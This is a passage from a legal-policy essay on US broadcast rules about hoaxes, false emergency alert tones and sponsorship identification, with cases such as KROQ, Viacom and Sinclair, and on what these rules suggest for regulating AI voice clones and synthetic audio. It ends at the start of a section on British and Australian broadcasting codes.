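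*The War of the Worlds* would not have matched the FCC's example, because it ran for about forty minutes between its first and second announcements. But that alone would not have broken the rule; the FCC would also have had to show that CBS could foresee substantial harm and had caused it. An FCC fact sheet for the public, archived in 2004, left all of this out. It described the 1938 programme, with its fake news bulletins, and said that "this type of broadcast is against the law". The FCC's later *Broadcasting False Information* was more careful, saying that knowingly false reports of crimes or catastrophes "could violate" the agency's rules.

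The presumption covers only fiction, so disclosing that audio is synthetic is not enough to gain it. Suppose a station plays a cloned voice reporting a chemical leak, and an announcer says beforehand that AI generated the voice. The disclosure is accurate, but it does not tell listeners that the leak is invented, because a station might use the same software for all its real weather warnings. To gain the presumption, the station would have to say that the event itself was fictional.

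### The broadcasters' objections

CBS, NBC, National Public Radio, the NAB and Haley, Bader & Potts all opposed the rule. The only support was an informal comment from one individual.

The broadcasters' main practical argument was that harmful hoaxes were rare and that stations already had enough reason to avoid them. CBS thought the FCC was underestimating the effect of its own admonitions, which could hurt a station at renewal. Others pointed to criminal and civil penalties, and NBC added that a station caught lying would lose listeners. The FCC answered that even rare hoaxes could seriously endanger the public, and that a fine would deter more than a reprimand. Neither side seems to have had much evidence about what deters a disc jockey. But all of these deterrents already existed when the five recent hoaxes aired, which weakened the broadcasters' case.

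Critics objected on constitutional grounds that vague words such as "harm" and "foreseeable" would make stations nervous about legitimate programmes. Haley, Bader & Potts complained that stations would have to carry out a complex legal analysis before airing anything. The FCC replied that courts routinely apply these concepts in injury cases, and that the concepts protected broadcasters by excluding accidents and trivial harm.

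The FCC also argued that the rule would survive the strictest test courts apply to limits on speech. It said that the government had a compelling interest in keeping police and emergency services available, and that a rule confined to knowing falsehoods that caused real harm was the least restrictive way to protect that interest. It quoted the Supreme Court's remark about a man falsely shouting fire in a theatre.

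*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), one of the rule's precedents, supports it less than it seems to. In that case, California's highest court upheld a jury verdict against a radio station whose contest led listeners to race to announced locations, killing another motorist. The station had urged people to do something dangerous, whereas a hoax usually doesn't urge listeners to do anything. The FCC acknowledged in a footnote that a later California decision had distinguished *Weirum* on this ground. The rule's requirement of actual harm is a firmer defence, because it means the government cannot punish a lie that causes no harm.

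### KROQ under the rule

The FCC never applied the 1992 rule to KROQ because the station's hoax aired two years earlier, but the facts are detailed enough to consider how the rule would have applied.

The confession was false and concerned a crime. Infinity's managers did not know it was false, but its employees Ryder and Baxter did. If their knowledge counts as Infinity's, the knowledge test is met. Infinity could have replied that the rule refers to what "the licensee knows", and that the FCC itself had found that the company was deceived. This would be a serious argument, but accepting it would defeat the purpose of the rule, since presenters could protect their employer by keeping quiet.

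Foreseeability looks easy to prove, because a station can expect the police to investigate a broadcast confession to murder. Detectives spent time and money on it, so the hoax diverted law enforcement. The harm only has to begin promptly, so the length of the search would not be a defence. Infinity might have argued that *Unsolved Mysteries* caused the work on the 400 leads, but the $12,170 bill would probably have been substantial enough without them.

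The FCC would then have had to choose the size of the fine. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Forfeiture proceedings* (2024) now sets a base fine of $7,000 for breaking the hoax rule, less than the $8,000 for a false distress signal or the $10,000 for failing to keep a station's public file in order.

### A station that airs a voice clone by mistake

Suppose someone sends a station a voice clone of the mayor saying that a dam has failed and ordering an evacuation. The newsroom believes it and puts it on air. Drivers crash as they leave town, and the police spend the night directing traffic.

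The false information concerns a catastrophe, and the broadcast has caused substantial, foreseeable harm. But the station has not broken the hoax rule, because nobody there knew that the recording was fake, even if the newsroom was careless and could have exposed the fake with one phone call to the mayor's office.

The FCC does not usually accept ignorance as an excuse. Pillsbury reports a case about phone calls on a Puerto Rico station, in which the FCC repeated that a licensee cannot escape liability for a violation "by claiming ignorance as to what was broadcast". That principle applies to rules a station can break unknowingly, but not to the hoax rule, which a station breaks only if it knows the information is false.

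The result depends on who made the clone and what the station knew. If a presenter made it, the case is much like KROQ's. If the mayor's office phones to say that the recording is fake and the station plays it again as genuine, the station does so knowingly. If an outside company bought the airtime and made the clone, the answer is less clear, because the FCC's order refers to employees. The licensee might still be in trouble for failing to control its airtime, as WHBI's owner was in the 1970s.

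The rule binds only those who hold a broadcast licence or a permit to build a station. It would not apply to the person who made and sent the clone, or to a platform that carried the same recording to more people than the station did.

### A nearly empty record

No forfeiture under the 1992 rule appears to be on record. The FCC does not seem to have said that it has never issued one, and an investigation may have ended quietly with a settlement or a warning.

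The best evidence comes from the FCC's *Free Press Emergency Petition for Inquiry Into Broadcast of False Information* (2020). Free Press, an advocacy group, had asked the agency to investigate stations that aired President Trump's statements about COVID-19. FCC staff refused within two weeks, writing that the agency had applied the rule narrowly and that broadcasters covering a fast-moving crisis were not knowingly deceiving anyone. They described three hoaxes, by KSHE, KROQ and WALE, all from before the rule existed. The staff were explaining why the FCC had adopted the rule, so their choice of examples does not prove that there were no later cases. Even so, a fine under the rule would have been an obvious thing to mention.

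Talkers' *FCC Chair Carr Threatens Media Over "Fake Polls"* (2026) reported that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, invoked broadcast hoaxes in an October 2026 warning to stations about "fake polls". The hoax rule covers false information about crimes and catastrophes, not polls.

One explanation for the lack of fines is that the rule worked. It is easy to obey, because stations only have to avoid inventing crimes and disasters. Licensees also have good reason to warn their presenters, since a fine at the legal maximum would hurt a small station. Lawyers such as Skall advise them to train staff and to call a lawyer before a doubtful stunt.

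The other explanation is that the rule is too narrow to use. Investigators have to prove what staff knew, what they could have expected and what harm the hoax directly caused. If a hoax includes an emergency tone, the FCC has an easier case under other rules, which do not require proof of harm. For other hoaxes, it can still send an admonition, which takes less work than a fine, under the general public-interest policies that the 1992 order left in place.

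Hoaxes from before the rule are some evidence that it is usable. The KROQ and WALE hoaxes would probably have broken it, and the KSLX and KIKX hoaxes might have too. If stations had kept airing such hoaxes at the rate of the late 1980s, the FCC would have had some strong cases to bring. The lack of strong cases suggests that blatant hoaxes became less common, although the threat of a fine may not be the reason. Station owners may also have been deterred by seeing Infinity order its presenters to repay the cost of a police investigation, and FCC lawyers question a dozen KROQ employees under oath.

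A count of hoax complaints before and after 1992 would help distinguish between the two explanations. The figure of about a dozen reports a year dates from 1991, and without a comparable figure for later years, the lack of fines is consistent with either.

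## False emergency alert tones

The 1992 hoax rule seems never to have led to a fine, but the narrower rule against false emergency alert tones has led to them regularly. Sixteen fines, proposed fines and settlements under that rule between 2013 and 2025 total about $4.8 million. Most of the companies had used the tones to promote something, make a joke or add a sound effect to a drama.

### How one broadcast sets off another

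The Emergency Alert System (EAS) lets the President and federal, state and local officials interrupt radio, television, cable and satellite programmes with a warning, for instance of a tornado or a child abduction. The FCC's *False, Fraudulent, or Unauthorized Use of the Emergency Alert System* (2019) describes the four parts of an alert. The first is three bursts of sound that encode the type of emergency, the area and how long the warning lasts. The second is the attention signal, two tones at 853 and 960 hertz played together for eight to 25 seconds. The third is a spoken message, and the fourth is more coded bursts that signal the equipment to return to normal programming.

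The attention signal alerts listeners, while the coded bursts carry the alert to equipment at other stations. This equipment monitors other stations' broadcasts and can rebroadcast an alert when it receives the codes. Because the codes travel as ordinary sound, a recording of an old alert can trigger the equipment as a new one would.

On 24 October 2014, *The Bobby Bones Show*, a morning programme on 82 country music stations, broadcast a clip of an old emergency alert test, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of iHeartCommunications, Inc* (2015). The host was complaining that a cable company's monthly test had interrupted a World Series baseball game, but the clip came from the first national test, held on 9 November 2011. It contained the code for a national emergency, which equipment must put ahead of any other programme. The code also contained the 2011 test's date, so equipment that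 checked dates strictly ignored the clip. Equipment at other stations treated the alert as live and passed it on, which set off false alerts in several states.

iHeart, which distributed the show, reported the incident to the FCC, admitted breaking the rules and agreed to pay $1 million. Its consent decree ran for three years. iHeart had to appoint a senior manager as compliance officer, train staff every year, report any breach within 15 days of discovering it and file four progress reports. It also had to switch its own alert equipment to strict date checking and make its best efforts to delete every copy of the tones from the systems that stored its recorded audio, so that a presenter could not play them by mistake.

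### No intent, no harm

The FCC adopted the rule in 1994 as section 11.45 of its regulations. Before that, it relied on the general ban on false distress signals, as it did against KSHE. Section 11.45 forbids anyone to "transmit or cause to transmit" the codes or the attention signal, or a recording or simulation of either. The exceptions are real emergencies, authorised tests and public service announcements about the alert system. These announcements must say explicitly that they are using the sounds to educate the public.

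A simulation is a sound that an average listener could reasonably mistake for the real codes or signal. Police, fire and civil defence sirens do not count, and neither do bells. A station can therefore play a siren in a comedy sketch without breaking this rule, but not a convincing imitation of the attention signal.

In March 2013, three media companies' cable networks ran a trailer for the film *Olympus Has Fallen* that used real alert sounds over pictures of the White House in flames, with the words "THIS IS NOT A TEST" on screen. The companies went on to test almost every other limit of the rule. One viewer in south-west Missouri, where tornadoes are common, complained that the whole family had run to the television and that a child had started to climb out of the bath.

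The companies admitted that they had run the trailer, that it contained the sounds and that there had been no emergency. They still denied liability, but the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2014) rejected their arguments. They said the rule bound only participants in the alert system, and the FCC pointed to the rule's words "no person". Viacom blamed the advertising agency that supplied the trailer. The FCC replied that Viacom had caused the transmission, because it had reviewed and accepted the trailer and sent it to cable operators, knowing that they would show it to subscribers. Viacom and NBCUniversal said nobody had meant to deceive viewers, who could see that it was a film advertisement. The FCC held that a breach of the rule requires neither deception nor an intent to deceive.

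Viacom had shown the trailer 57 times on seven networks. Most of the networks had separate east and west coast feeds, so the FCC counted 108 transmissions and proposed a fine of $1,120,000. NBCUniversal faced $530,000 for 38 transmissions and ESPN $280,000 for 13. NBCUniversal paid. Viacom and ESPN asked for a reduction, which the FCC refused in January 2015, according to TV Technology's *FCC Upholds $1.4 Million EAS Fine Against Viacom, ESPN*.

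The base fine is $8,000 per violation, but the FCC also considers how many networks carried the sounds, for how many days, how large the audience was, and whether the sounds set off any equipment. The fine per airing can therefore vary. ESPN, for example, paid about twice as much per transmission as Viacom.

The same notice describes two earlier fines against Turner Broadcasting, of $25,000 for a promotion of the talk show *Conan* and $200,000 for a Best Buy advertisement featuring the rapper A$AP Rocky.

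### Three seconds of football

On 28 November 2021 Fox promoted an upcoming football game with a short comic segment. Its producers had taken about three seconds of the emergency alert attention signal from a YouTube video. Staff reviewed the segment before it aired and asked for no changes. Fox had a written policy against using the tones but admitted that nobody who made or reviewed the segment had fully understood the policy.

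The segment went out on 18 Fox-owned stations and 190 affiliated stations, and on satellite and ordinary radio. In its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2023), the FCC started with $8,000 for each of the 18 stations, or $144,000. It raised the total to $504,000 because the stations reached so many people, Fox had been promoting its own programme, and Fox had also sent the segment to other broadcasters.

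The FCC could not fine Fox separately for supplying the segment to those other broadcasters, because the time limit had passed, but it could still fine Fox as the holder of 18 licences. Fox had also posted the segment on Twitter, Instagram and Facebook, which the FCC recorded in a footnote but did not mention when working out the fine.

### Other cases

The FCC (2019) announced four settlements on one day in August 2019, all with three-year compliance plans, according to *FCC Issues Sweeping Enforcement Advisory* by the law firm Wiley. Three more cases come from *TV Station Agrees to $55,000 Payment for EAS Tones* (Broadcast Law Blog, 2017), the FCC (2024) and *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (Nevada Broadcasters Association, 2024).

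| Year | Company and programme | Extent | Amount | Compliance terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | TEGNA: a football team's advertisement on a Jacksonville station | 4 airings | $55,000 | Three years, across the whole company |
| 2019 | ABC: *Jimmy Kimmel Live!* | One episode, sent to 250 stations | $395,000 | Three years |
| 2019 | AMC: *The Walking Dead* | One episode, transmitted 8 times | $104,000 | Three years |
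| 2019 | Discovery: *Lone Star Law* | One episode, transmitted 8 times | $68,000 | Three years |
| 2019 | Meruelo: promotion for a Los Angeles morning radio show | 139 airings on two stations | $67,000 | Three years |
| 2024 | ESPN: promotion for the basketball season | 6 apparent violations | $146,976 (proposed) | None at that stage |
| 2024 | Paramount: *Entertainment Tonight*, a radio newscast and *Young Sheldon* | 3 programmes | $244,952 | Compliance plan |

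Meruelo paid less than $500 per airing, while a single episode cost ABC almost six times Meruelo's total.

Few of these companies seem to have known that they were breaking a rule. ABC cited a misunderstanding about whether it could use the tone. The Jacksonville station broadcast the advertisement without reviewing it, and a manager noticed the tones only after it had aired four times. *Lone Star Law* included a real alert that the crew received on their phones while filming game wardens after Hurricane Harvey. Phone alerts use the same attention signal, and a parallel rule prohibits its misuse. Paramount admitted violations in two of its programmes but not in *Young Sheldon*.

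ABC's sketch made fun of a national test of phone alerts. A New York station, WNEW-FM, also mocked the test in a skit on 3 October 2018, the day ABC's sketch aired. The FCC proposed a $20,000 fine for WNEW-FM, according to Radio Online's *FCC Issues $20,000 NAL to WNEW/New York Over EAS Tones*.

ESPN is the clearest repeat offender. According to Radio Online's *FCC Proposes $146,976 Fine Against ESPN for EAS Violations*, the FCC considered ESPN's 2015 and 2021 fines when it set the proposed 2024 fine, which works out at about $24,500 per violation, three times the base amount.

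The most recent settlement, the FCC's *Consent Decree* (2025), concerns an episode of the BBC's *Witness History* about chasing tornadoes, which aired in May 2023. American Public Media Group ran it on 46 of its own stations and supplied it to about 500 others. The group agreed to pay $86,400 and follow a two-year compliance plan, according to Antenna (2025), a newsletter on communications law.

The 500 or so other stations also transmitted the tones, which is enough to break the rule, but this settlement was with the distributor. American Public Media said in a letter to its stations that some of them had complained and that the BBC, further up the chain, had updated its procedures.

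### False alerts from intruders

Intruders have also broken into broadcasters' systems and sent out false alerts. Fining a station does little to stop an intruder, so in June 2026 the FCC ordered stations to secure their systems. They had until 29 September to adopt strong passwords, install current security updates and put a firewall around every part of the chain that carries a programme to air. Broadcast Law Blog's *New Security Obligations for Broadcasters Required by September 29* notes that a 2022 proposal would also have required a full cybersecurity plan and an annual filing.

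Section 11.45 also requires a station to email the FCC within 24 hours of discovering that it has sent a false alert. Fox sent the email in 2021, but the FCC did not lower the proposed fine in return, because the report was compulsory.

In the same month the FCC (2026) proposed that equipment should authenticate every alert before transmitting it, and that each alert should carry a unique number to help block duplicates. Public comment closed in September (FCC, *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System*, 2026). If authentication works, a clip like iHeart's would no longer trigger alerts on other stations, but people listening to the station that played it would still hear what sounded like an emergency.

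### Why the rule is easy to enforce

To fine KROQ under the hoax rule, the FCC would have had to show what the station's staff knew, what harm they could have foreseen and what harm followed. Section 11.45 required none of this, so the FCC could fine Viacom using a recording, a broadcast schedule and confirmation that there had been no emergency, all of which Viacom supplied. The FCC could also use the schedule to count the violations and multiply the fine accordingly.

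The tones are also easy to recognise, even for viewers who know nothing about the programme, and when viewers complain, the regulator can check the recording. Within three days of the film trailer's first airing, the Society of Broadcast Engineers had emailed ESPN to warn of possible fines, and the advertising agency had told networks to pull the trailer.

The signal was just as short and fixed in 1994, but Viacom pointed out that the FCC had long taken no action under the rule. The FCC did not dispute this and replied that it had received few complaints. A detectable signal made the rule easier to enforce, but someone still had to report the violation and the agency had to decide to act.

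The rule does not prevent every misuse, since a new alert-tone case still arises every year or two. Large companies with lawyers and written policies kept breaking the rule, usually because an editor or producer didn't know about it. The near absence of hoax fines, by contrast, could mean that hoaxes became rare.

### Could a sound generator refuse to make the tones?

The alert tones are a reserved signal, which only certain people may use and only for one purpose. A developer could apply the same idea by building a generator that won't produce them. There seems to be no public survey of how current voice and sound generators respond when a user asks for an emergency alert. Section 11.45 does not require their makers to refuse, and a developer would be liable only if it transmitted the tones or caused their transmission. The FCC held Viacom responsible because it had accepted a particular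 trailer and sent it out for broadcast, which is much more than selling a general-purpose tool.

The developer could block the attention signal fairly simply by checking the finished audio for strong tones at 853 and 960 hertz together. Refusing requests that contain the words "emergency alert" would not be enough, since a user could ask for two high beeps instead. Ordinary music would seldom set off the check, because each frequency falls about halfway between neighboring piano keys. The block would be only a small inconvenience to legitimate users, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency already provides simulated codes for public service announcements.

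A frequency check would still miss some of what the rule forbids. KSHE's 1991 tone was a common bleep that activated no equipment, yet listeners mistook it for the real signal. A developer who wants to catch every convincing imitation would need software that judges sounds as an average listener would.

Even a perfect block on generating the tones would have prevented few of the known violations. iHeart played an old recording, Fox copied the tones from a video, and Discovery's crew filmed a real alert. Checking audio just before broadcast, or when a user uploads it to a platform, would catch copied tones as well as generated ones, though a platform would have to decide how to handle news reports and old recordings of genuine alerts.

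A person's voice is much harder to reserve because it has no fixed waveform. Nobody says the same sentence in exactly the same way twice. A generator designed to block imitations of a mayor would need a sample of the mayor's voice and a similarity threshold, and it would also block the voices of some people who simply sound like the mayor.

The alert tones also have almost no innocent uses, so the FCC can ban them without asking why a station played them. But cloned voices have many innocent uses, such as reading the mayor's announcements in other languages or performing a comedian's parody. If a rule allowed these uses, the regulator would have to check permission and purpose, which would make the rule harder to enforce than section 11.45.

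Section 11.45 also does not cover deception by voice alone. A recording in which a mayor's cloned voice announces that a dam has failed does not violate it unless the recording also contains the alert tones, even if a siren sounds in the background. The closest thing to a reserved signal for synthetic speech may be an audio watermark. Like the alert tones, it is a known pattern that software can look for, but the developer has to add it rather than leave it out.

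## Sponsorship identification: saying who supplied the material

Listeners cannot hear whether somebody paid for a programme, whereas they can recognise emergency alert tones if they know them. The station therefore has to find out from the people who made the deal and then tell the audience. This is the broadcast duty closest to a provenance rule, because it concerns where material came from and not whether it is true.

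### Payola and the 1960 law

Section 317 of the Communications Act of 1934 kept the 1927 requirement that stations name whoever paid for a broadcast. It applied only to payments the station received, so if a record company slipped cash to a disc jockey, the station had nothing to announce.

Two scandals drew attention to hidden deals of this kind. In 1959 a congressional subcommittee investigated television quiz shows whose producers had secretly given favoured contestants the answers. Charles Van Doren, a champion on *Twenty-One*, confessed that November. The subcommittee then turned to radio, where record companies had been paying disc jockeys to play their songs, a practice called payola. Listeners assumed that a disc jockey played a record often because it was good or popular.

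Congress changed the law in September 1960. It made rigging a quiz show a crime, extended section 317, and added what is now section 507, which covers people who make or take payments behind the station's back. (The U.S. Code prints section 507 under the number 508, so both numbers are in use.)

### The announcement and the reports behind it

Section 317 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code applies when a station receives "money, service or other valuable consideration" for airing material. At the time of the broadcast, the station must announce that the material was paid for or furnished, and by whom. For an ordinary commercial, the name of the product is enough if it makes the sponsor obvious.

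Since 1960 the station has also had to use "reasonable diligence" to get the information it needs for the announcement from its employees and from anyone else it deals with directly on a programme. If it learns that a disc jockey took money, it must make the announcement as if the station itself had been paid.

Section 507 helps stations find out about payments by requiring the people involved to report them. Before the broadcast, an employee who accepts payment for airing something must tell the station, and so must the person who pays. Anyone who pays or accepts money to put something into a programme during production must report it to the payee's employer, to whoever commissioned the programme, or to the station. Anyone who supplies a programme must pass on what they know, or have heard from others, about such payments. If a drinks company pays a producer to feature its brand in a syndicated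 show, the producer can tell the syndicator, which must tell the stations, which must tell their listeners.

These duties bind people who hold no licence. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of payments to individuals connected with broadcasts* (2017), a violation is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The FCC can also fine a licensee that breaks section 507 when supplying programmes to other stations.

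In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* (2017), Brendan Carr, now the FCC's chairman, gave two reasons for the rules: they let the public tell paid programming from independent work, and they stop companies from gaining an advantage over competitors by buying coverage that isn't identified as paid.

### Free footage that looks like news

Stations receive a great deal of free material, and Congress did not want them to make an announcement every time they played a free record. Section 317 therefore does not require an announcement for goods or services that a supplier provides free, or nearly free, for use in a broadcast. The station must still make one if the supplier provided them in return for a mention of a person, product or brand beyond what the use of the item reasonably calls for.

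This exception is hard to apply to a video news release, a ready-made report that a company or government agency sends to newsrooms, because someone has to decide how much of the product the story needed to show. Suppose the maker of a cold remedy sends out a report on winter colds. A station that uses a few seconds of the laboratory footage probably owes viewers no announcement. If the station runs the whole report, with several close-ups of the packet, the company has arguably exchanged free footage for publicity, and the station should name the company.

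The rules are stricter for political programmes and those on controversial issues. If a supplier offers free material to induce a station to air one, the FCC may require an announcement even if the programme never mentions a brand. The FCC has reminded stations and cable operators in a public notice that these requirements apply to video news releases, and the FCC (2020) cited that notice when it settled its case against Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large owner of television stations.

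Cases are simpler when a station has taken payment. The FCC found that Sonshine, a television licensee, had aired five episodes of *The Right Side with Armstrong Williams*, a commentator's programme, on ten occasions between January and July 2004 in return for consideration, without a sponsorship announcement. The FCC also made findings about Sinclair in the same notice.

### Sinclair and the cancer institute

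In April 2016 an anonymous complainant told the FCC that Sinclair was airing paid stories as news. The Huntsman Cancer Foundation, which raises money for a cancer hospital in Salt Lake City, had signed a contract with Sinclair. Broadcast Law Blog's *Proposed $13,376,200 Fine Illustrates FCC Concern Over Sponsorship Identification Issues* (2017) says the contract was to air advertising for the hospital and develop programming about its work.

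KUTV, Sinclair's station in Salt Lake City, produced the material and sent it to the others. Some of it consisted of 60- to 90-second stories that resembled independent news reports, and the rest of half-hour programmes. The FCC's count of apparent violations appears in Davis+Gilbert's *FCC Proposes $13.3M Fine Against Sinclair Broadcast Group* (2018), a law firm's summary:

| What went wrong | Airings |
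|---|---|
| Sinclair's own stations (64 of them) made no announcement | 1,366 |
| Sinclair's own stations said the programme was paid for but did not clearly name the sponsor | 71 |
| Stations that Sinclair supplied made no announcement | 278 |
| Stations that Sinclair supplied did not clearly name the sponsor | 8 |
| Total | 1,723 |

The 286 airings on other companies' stations came under section 507 because Sinclair had not told those stations that the foundation was paying. The 71 deficient announcements show that disclosing a payment is not enough, because a viewer who hears only that somebody paid can't judge what the sponsor wanted.

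The base fine was $4,000 per airing, or $6,892,000 in all. In December 2017 the FCC proposed $13,376,200, almost twice that and more than three times its previous record for this kind of violation. Next TV's *FCC Proposes $13M Sinclair Fine Over Paid Programming* reports that the FCC cited the gravity of the offence and Sinclair's history of breaking other rules. Two commissioners dissented because they wanted a fine of more than $82 million, about $48,000 per airing.

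Sinclair (2017) blamed "simple human error" and pointed out that the segments were about preventing and treating cancer and had harmed no viewer. Neither point was a defence. The rule applies even if the stories are true and harm nobody. Sinclair had signed the contract, so it could not claim that it had failed to discover the payment. Human error is still a plausible explanation for how the number grew so large, because one omission at KUTV could go out on dozens of stations.

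The case ended in May 2020 with a consent decree. Sinclair admitted the sponsorship violations, paid $48 million and accepted a four-year compliance plan, according to the FCC's *Commission Adopts Order and Enters into Consent Decree with Sinclair Broadcast Group* (2020). The payment resolved three investigations, as Next TV's *Sinclair Consent Decree Could Be Released in 'Next Few Days'* reports, including one into what Sinclair had told the FCC during a failed attempt to buy Tribune Media.

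Sinclair had another reason to settle, because its first licence renewal applications were due on 1 June and the decree removed the investigations from the FCC's consideration. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks thought the settlement was too lenient. In *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2020), he objected that future applicants would conclude they could get away with almost anything for "a big enough check", though his complaint was mostly about Sinclair's candour over the Tribune deal.

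### Programmes from foreign governments

Until 2021 a station could comply with section 317 by naming a sponsor without disclosing the sponsor's ties to a foreign state. An arm of the Chinese government had used a subsidiary to lease nearly all the airtime on a station in the Washington area, where it broadcast programmes favourable to China without disclosing the connection. The FCC had also heard that Russia was paying middlemen to find American airtime for its state media.

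The FCC's 2021 order dealt with leases, in which a buyer (the lessee) pays for a block of airtime and fills it. If a foreign government, political party or agent supplied the programme, the station had to say so on air. To find out, it had to take five steps:

1. Tell the lessee about the rule.
2. Ask whether the lessee is a foreign governmental entity.
3. Ask whether the lessee knows of any such entity further back in production or distribution that offered an inducement to air the programme.
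4. Look up the lessee in the Justice Department's register of foreign agents and in the FCC's reports on foreign media outlets.
5. Keep a record of all this.

The NAB, the broadcasters' trade body, and two other groups challenged the fourth step, and in July 2022 the D.C. Circuit struck it down. Section 317 requires a station to get information from its employees and the people it deals with directly, not from a government website. The court said the section creates "a duty of inquiry, not a duty of investigation", and that a station is not responsible for the truth of what it is told. So the FCC could require a station to ask a lessee whether it was a foreign agent, but not to check the public list of foreign agents. The Yale Journal on Regulation critique *NAB v. FCC* argues that the judges took the provision out of context and misread it even on its own terms.

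In 2024 the FCC addressed the ruling by giving stations two options. The station and the lessee can each sign a one-page certification, or the station can ask the lessee to search for its own name on the two government sites and send back screenshots. Commissioner Brendan Carr dissented from other parts of the order but agreed that this fixed the legal defect (Carr, 2024, *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr*).

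The FCC also applied the rule to political issue advertisements and paid public service announcements, which are not leases in the usual sense. It exempted advertisements for commercial products and those placed by candidates, who already have to identify themselves under other laws.

### "The right questions, not the right answers"

The NAB sued again and lost in August 2025. It argued that the paperwork would fall mostly on innocent lessees, because almost none are foreign governments, and that the FCC was regulating lessees, which section 317 gives it no power to do.

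Writing for the court in *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson replied that a disclosure rule has to cover a whole industry to expose a few bad actors. She also accepted the FCC's answer that the order requires nothing of lessees. Stations "must ask the right questions, not require the right answers", she wrote, so a station that asks has complied even if the lessee refuses to reply or lies.

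Broadcasters also have a commercial objection. Pillsbury complains in a post on the rule that stations have no legal right to demand anything of their suppliers, who can take their business to "literally every other form of media" without facing such questions. Political advertisers change their commercials constantly before an election, and some would be offended by the suggestion that a foreign government was behind them. Pillsbury's example is a recruiting advertisement for the US Navy. A station would need proof that the Navy does not represent a foreign state, because the Navy isn't selling a commercial product.

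The FCC's answer about lessees resolves the legal complaint, because a station does not have to get a reply it cannot compel. It does little about the commercial complaint, because an advertiser who dislikes the form can still buy time online. A short form helps, and the FCC reduced the burden further by requiring stations to repeat the inquiry only once a year when the same lessee renews a lease for the same programme, according to TV Technology's *FCC Delays Implementation of Foreign Sponsorship Rules*.

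After two postponements, the certification and screenshot requirement took effect on 7 June 2026 for new and renewed leases. The FCC suspended it for issue advertisements and paid public service announcements for up to two years while it weighs the costs against the benefits. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Further Delays* (2026) notes that the FCC's record contains no evidence of foreign governments sponsoring such material. Henderson had thought this gap unimportant, because hidden sponsorship is by nature hard to observe. The FCC had made the same argument in court before it decided to reconsider the requirement.

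The suspension leaves one duty in place. If a station actually knows that a foreign government is behind an advertisement, it must say on air which entity paid and on behalf of which country.

### The same duties for a platform

Sponsorship identification rules require broadcasters to ask who supplied material, tell the audience and keep a record. Lawmakers could place the same three duties on platforms that host synthetic audio. Some platforms already ask uploaders to declare AI use, and the FCC has proposed that stations ask political advertisers whether they used AI.

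The duty to ask would require a question on the upload form. The form could ask whether AI generated or substantially altered a voice in the recording, and whether that voice imitates a real person. This would be more useful than "Did you use AI?", which is too broad because someone who used software to remove background noise would have to say yes.

The question about earlier links in the chain matters more on a platform than at a station, because the uploader often did not make the file. Someone who reposts the fake evacuation order from the mayor may not know where it came from. The form therefore needs a "don't know" option, and the law would have to specify what happens when an uploader chooses it. Under the foreign-sponsorship rules, a station that gets this answer has met its obligation, but a platform that stopped there would publish the fake with no label.

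The platform would carry out the duty to tell by turning a "yes" into a label. Section 317 requires a sponsorship announcement to give a name, whereas an AI label describes only how the recording was made. A rule closer to section 317 would make the platform name whoever commissioned the audio. That would help listeners judge a fake endorsement, but it would also expose satirists and dissidents who use a synthetic voice so that nobody recognises their own.

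Keeping the record would be easier for a platform than for a station. Station staff have to send out certifications and chase replies, and they must keep their notes for at least a year and often until the licence term ends. A platform's software can store each answer automatically. A regulator could then check whether the platform had asked, without listening to the recordings. An uploader who ticked "no" when the answer was yes has also made a false statement, and can't claim to have overlooked the rule.

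That is useful only if somebody can find the uploader. A lessee signs a contract and pays the station, so the station usually knows who the lessee is, but an account on a platform may carry a false name. Lies about using AI are also harder to discover than lies about payment. A payment involves at least two people and tends to leave a contract or a bank record. In the Sinclair case, after a complaint, investigators found an agreement that set out what the foundation was buying. One person can clone a voice at home without telling anyone, and may leave no paperwork.

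Requiring suppliers to pass on what they know, as Section 507 does, could be a partial remedy. A toolmaker knows that its product generated a file and can use signed metadata to tell each later recipient, much as a syndicator has to tell a station about a payment. The chain of reports breaks when somebody strips out the metadata, just as it broke when Sinclair failed to tell the stations it supplied.

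A platform could also check uploaded files for watermarks itself. The 2022 ruling against searches rested on the wording of section 317, so it wouldn't stop Congress from writing a different duty for platforms. But Henderson upheld the 2024 rule partly because broadcasters hold licences to use scarce public airwaves, and a platform could argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to it. Software could check a file for a watermark with less effort than a station needs to look up a lessee. If it found one, the platform would have actual knowledge and could label the recording regardless of the uploader's answer. If it found none, the platform would still have only the uploader's word, because some voice generators add no watermark.

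## British and Australian codes: misleading programmes and synthetic presenters

An American station can mislead its listeners about most subjects without breaking the FCC's rules on hoaxes and sponsorship. British broadcasters have a general duty not to mislead their audience. Their regulator, Ofcom, told them in 2023 that this duty and its other existing rules would be enough to deal with AI. Australia's commercial radio stations have had a rule specifically about AI since July 2026, but it applies only when a synthetic voice hosts a programme.

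### Rules 2.2 and 5.1

In Britain, rule 2.2 of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code (*Section two*, 2021) requires that factual programmes, factual items and "portrayals of factual matters" not "materially mislead the audience".

The word "materially" limits the rule's scope. According to Ofcom's *Guidance Notes* (2017), the rule covers content that misleads people in a way that causes or could cause harm or offence. Ofcom considers the context, the programme's editorial approach and the nature of the misleading material, but above all the actual or potential effect. If a viewer complains only that a documentary got a fact wrong, Ofcom will not consider the complaint.

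Ofcom regulates accuracy for its own sake only in news. Rule 5.1 requires broadcasters to report news with "due accuracy", where "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and the nature of the programme (Antoniou, 2023, *Ofcom guidance to broadcasters on synthetic media*).

Neither rule depends on what the broadcaster knew. A newsroom that mistook a voice clone for the mayor and aired its false evacuation order would not break the American hoax rule. Ofcom would ask whether the report was duly accurate, and would probably count it against the station that nobody had phoned the mayor's office. Potential harm is also enough to breach Rule 2.2, but not the hoax rule.

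Some rules in the same section of the code are more specific. Rule 2.10 says that simulated news must leave "no reasonable possibility" that the audience will mistake it for real news. CBS would have struggled to meet that standard with *The War of the Worlds*. Rule 2.7 requires a broadcaster that demonstrates the paranormal for entertainment to make this clear to the audience. This duty to disclose applies whether or not anyone would have been fooled.

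### The phone-in competitions

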